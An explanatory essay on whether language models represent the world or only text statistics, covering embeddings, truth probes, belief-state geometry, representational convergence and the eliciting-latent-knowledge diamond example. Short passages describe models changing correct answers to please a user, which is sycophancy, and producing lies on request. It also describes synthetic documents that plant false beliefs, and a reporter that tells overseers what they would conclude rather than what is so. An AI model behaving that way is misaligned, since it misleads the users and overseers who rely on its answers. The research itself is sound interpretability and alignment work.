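Pre-training also rewards a model for predicting what an author will write, whether or not it is true. A model that recognises a flat-earther's style should predict a flat-earther's next sentence. The fact that the Earth is round still helps with prediction, because it affects what many other authors write.

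### Months without their neighbours

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied how a hidden variable can get into a representation through many words at once. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the same circle in word embeddings, which are much simpler models that assign each word a list of numbers. Embeddings learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant statistic is approximately

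log(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ × Pⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two appear together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each appears. It is positive when they appear together more often than chance would predict.

How strongly the names of two months co-occur in text depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that such a pattern produces waves in the embedding. If m is the number of the month, its two main coordinates are proportional to cos(30° × m) and sin(30° × m), so the months lie on a circle. Similar reasoning explains why researchers can decode the dates of events and the latitudes of cities from language models. Decoding a map from a model is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything beyond which words go together.

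The researchers then deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. The circle remained in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the time of year also affecting many other words, such as "snow" and "skiing" in sentences about January. The deleted sentences were only some of the measurements of the season, and the rest were enough to recover it.

This is good evidence that a representation can depend on a variable behind the words rather than on one set of word pairs. However, the remaining measurements were all text. If most of the writers lived in the northern hemisphere, they would associate December with snow, and deleting more sentences at random would not correct this.

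### What the training selects for

Theories of content try to settle whether the circle is about seasons or words. The best-known sceptical argument is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which Williams retells. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus cannot mean anything by "coconut" because it has no way to connect the signal with coconuts.

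Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model's internal states can be about the world even if it has received only text. They require that a state carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes, and that training selected the state because that information was useful. A state learned from text can meet the first condition because people who live in the world produce the text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that people also know many things only through other people's words.

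For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which human raters reward answers that are helpful and accurate. They hold that if a state survives this stage because it helps the model give true answers, the state is about whatever makes those answers true. In a later post, they argue more tentatively that pre-training may sometimes be enough, as with models that learn to predict the moves of a board game.

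The usual example is Othello-GPT, which was trained only on lists of Othello moves. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how researchers decoded the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When the researchers changed the internal state for one square, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that the model computes the position from many local rules that sometimes conflict, so its map of the board may not be very coherent. Othello also differs from ordinary language, because sentences about Poland depend on Poland much more loosely than legal moves depend on the board.

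Williams starts from structural correspondence, in which relations among a system's internal states mirror relations among things outside it. Such correspondences are so common that one could exist by chance between a frog's brain and a group of asteroids. He therefore counts a correspondence as representation only if the system exploits it. The system's processing must respond to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well they match the outside ones.

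Success depends in turn on the task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital but still the best prediction of what people write next. According to Williams, a model that has only been pre-trained has the task of prediction, while one fine-tuned on raters' feedback can have the task of giving true answers. He allows that the first model might still use the real capitals as a step towards its predictions. For example, it could imitate someone who is bad at geography by starting with the right answer and changing it.

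He also suggests an experiment to find out. People often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, though neither city is the capital. A researcher could adjust a model's internal geometry to fit either the real capitals or these habits of speech, and see which change improves its performance more. In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this with the locations of cities. Pushing a model's activity away from a city's true coordinates made the model worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't try a corresponding change based on word statistics, so the experiment doesn't show which structure the model was using.

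In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory argues that word embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Ruth Millikan's term for states that both describe something and direct behaviour. On his account, embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. This fits simple embeddings well, since they learn only from those contexts, but it does not follow that every state in a large language model has the same kind of content.

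*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) extends the sceptical view to language models, arguing that their states represent co-occurrence statistics after pre-training and human beliefs after fine-tuning. It also holds that a system can understand things relevant to the world without having states directed at the world. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) similarly argues against Coelho Mollo and Millière that the model derives its connection to the world from its raters.

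The Kraków example supports these critics. Raters who hadn't heard about the move would reward "Warsaw" and penalise "Kraków", so the reward depends on the facts only through the raters' beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters' approval selects for useful states because raters are usually right. I find the critics more convincing where raters supply all the feedback. Their argument is weaker when the feedback comes from running a program to see whether it works, because the reward then doesn't have to depend on anyone's beliefs.

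### Truth or what people say

As with the spawning frog, we can't tell what a state follows just from what it is about. To test whether language models represent the world or the text, researchers have looked for a state that follows whether a statement is true. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions in the activity of language models that separated true statements from false ones and often worked on new kinds of statement. A decoder for such a direction is called a truth probe.

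A truth probe could be detecting something simpler than truth, such as whether the words in a sentence often appear together. "Paris is in France" is true, and "Paris" and "France" often appear together. Negated sentences help distinguish truth from word association, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true even though "Paris" and "Australia" do not often appear together.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones, which means they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. From the middle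 layers onward, the probes worked on both. Apparently, the early layers encode something like whether the words fit together, and the later ones encode something closer to truth.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with decoders that see only a statement's wording. A wording decoder trained on statements that one number is larger than another got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The published probe was right 7 per cent of the time in a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and 55 per cent of the time in one with 70 billion. The smaller model's result is close to what a probe would get from wording alone.

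Researchers also disagree about whether models have one truth direction or many. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly pointed in very different directions, though probes for recalling facts worked on each other's tasks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that models have both general and specific directions. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about fiction and ethical judgements.

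The same probes failed on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model changed its answer to a science question after a user with an invented doctorate preferred a different one. In the second, the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. On these reversed labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked what the user expected would score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55 on both kinds, so in the second case they tracked neither.

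A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. But adding the general direction to a smaller model's activations made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while adding most of the specific directions made it slightly better. The model may therefore not use the general direction, even though researchers can decode it.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested more directly whether probes follow what a particular person would say. The researchers had a Llama model play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light waves, and 120 false statements that the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average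 1.

Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character made it identify as that character about 98 per cent of the time, but raised the probe's scores for falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05. A more intensive kind of character training raised them by 0.124. So when the character's beliefs conflict with the modern consensus, the probe's scores still mostly follow the consensus.

However, the scores were well above 0. After fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the characters believed scored 0.43, which implies about 0.38 before any role-play. This may be because the probe partly tracks what people have said in print, and people once asserted these things seriously, or because these falsehoods are subtler than the ones the researchers used to set the scale.

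*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as fact. Truth probes then classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Like the broken sensor, the documents misreported a world that had not changed, and the models' internal state matched the documents.

But this test is severe, because the pooling learner would also have failed if someone had tampered with most of its thermometers. A fairer version would corrupt one kind of source at a time, such as news reports, and leave textbooks and travel diaries alone.

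*Believe It or Not* found that stating the false claim in a prompt also changed the probes' outputs, but Sturgeon and colleagues found little change from prompts that assigned a character. This may be because a prompt that presents a claim as fact gives the model evidence for it, while an instruction to play Darwin gives no evidence about the aether.

### Beliefs about a hidden source

Comparing a model's state with everything that affects real text is hard, so researchers can instead generate text from a source with known hidden states. The ideal predictor of this text tracks a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Adam Shai and colleagues found these belief states in small transformers trained on such text.

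Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six ordinary language models that had not been trained on the sources. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 sources, with no explanation. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear decoders could recover the belief states, with a best r² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the source.

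A belief state can contain more than the probabilities of the next letter. Suppose a source has three hidden states and emits only F or Q. It emits F with probability 0.9 from states 1 and 2, and 0.2 from state 3. The beliefs (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) both give

P(F) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

The two beliefs give the same probabilities for the next letter, but they can give different probabilities for later letters if states 1 and 2 lead to different states. A model that stored only next-letter probabilities couldn't distinguish the two beliefs.

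In two of the four families of sources, decoders recovered the belief state from the models' activity more accurately than any linear decoder could from the next-letter probabilities. In another family, the belief state and the next-letter probabilities contain the same information, and this advantage disappeared, as expected. When the researchers moved a model's activity towards a different belief state, its predictions moved towards those implied by that belief. Using random beliefs had no such effect. The researchers have not yet shown that the information beyond what is needed to predict the next letter affects the model's later predictions.

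*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on text from two hidden processes that influence each other. The transformer encoded a separate belief about each process, with an r² of at least 0.992. This suggests that a network can separate two causes of its text even when they interact.

These are the clearest cases of a model encoding something that never appears in its text. But the hidden slider example showed that predictions about enough future readings can contain the same information as beliefs about a hidden state, so tracking the belief state may amount to summarising what the text so far implies about the text to come. Because these sources have only one channel, false letters would mislead even an ideal predictor.

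### Other languages, pictures and models

Translation changes the words of a text but keeps most of the facts. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same internal features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, along with others specific to the language. A feature that responds in all three languages cannot be tied to one written word, but it could still follow a belief that speakers of all three share.

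Pictures are a more independent source, because a photograph does not depend on what an author has read. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which states that models become more alike as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the underlying idea that images and texts are projections of one reality, which better models come closer to representing. This resembles the claim that different learners will share natural latents.

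*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives some of the strongest evidence for the hypothesis because it concerns what the representations do. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a model's activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, and the same rotation worked approximately for other words. When they rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one region of an image, the vision-language model reported the corresponding object there and nowhere else.

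The result shows that the text-only model's direction for a word can have the same function in a model that receives pictures. But a vision-language model has also learned from text, which could explain some of the similarity.

Critics accept some convergence but doubt how far it goes. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives the example of searching for the nearest match to a photograph of a car. A vision model may return a car in the same pose, while a language model returns a caption about the same make of car in any pose, so the two models organise cars differently. The paper also reports that stronger language models tend to align better with vision, but that this trend weakens for newer models.

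*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models agree fairly well about which items are related and much less about how far apart they are. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found them most alike in the layers that process the input, and most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Part of the similarity came from their shared architecture, since even untrained models showed some of it.

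Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis point out that people made both the photographs and the texts, so even full convergence between vision and language models would not settle whether language models represent the world or the text. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that what the two kinds of model share matches human judgements of meaning. We would expect this result whether both had captured the world or only what people notice in it.

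### The diamond in the vault

The hardest example comes from a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge by the Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. Part of the system is a network that has learned to predict the footage. The owners also want to train this network to answer "Is the diamond there?" It could answer from an internal state that tracks the diamond or from one that tracks what the camera shows.

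Suppose there is also a scale under the diamond. Some possible nights are:

| Night | Diamond | Camera shows | Scale | Label from the footage | Label from opening the vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | There | Diamond | Loaded | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Gone | Empty stand | Empty | No | No |
| Theft, photograph over the lens | Gone | Diamond | Empty | Yes | No |
| Lens shows an old picture of an empty stand | There | Empty stand | Loaded | No | Yes |
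| Theft, photograph and a stone of equal weight | Gone | Diamond | Loaded | Yes | No |

On the first two kinds of night, both states give the same answer, so no number of such nights can separate them. If the labels come from people who watch the footage, adding the other kinds would make training favour the camera state. Suppose a thief uses a photograph on one night in 2,000. Over 10,000 nights, an answer based on the camera state would match every label, while one based on the diamond would be marked wrong about five times.

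Labels from opening the vault could separate them, but only on nights when the diamond and the picture disagree. If the owners opened the vault on 100 random nights, they would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including such a theft, so they would do better to stage thefts themselves. Staging the third kind of night would rule out a state that depends only on the camera, but not one that indicates a diamond only when both the camera and the scale do. That state would still fail on the fourth and fifth kinds of night. Each staged theft rules out another wrong state, but the owners can stage only the tricks they think of.

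The report's worst case is a state for what a human would conclude from the evidence. If the owners can recognise a real diamond on every training night, this state matches their labels as well as the state for the diamond does. The two states differ only when a theft is too clever for the owners to detect, and the owners can't label those nights correctly. The same is true of a language model's states for "this is so" and "informed people would say this is so". Mistakes corrected since Darwin's time can help distinguish the truth from what Darwin would have said, but no one can label the mistakes that everyone still makes.

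Unlabelled footage can help with part of this problem. If the photograph sometimes falls off the lens during the night, the footage after that depends on whether the diamond is still there. A network trained on such footage can predict it better by keeping track of the diamond while the photograph hides it. The network may then have one state for the diamond and another for what the owners would conclude. If all the owners' labels fit both states, training does not determine which one the network uses to answer their questions.
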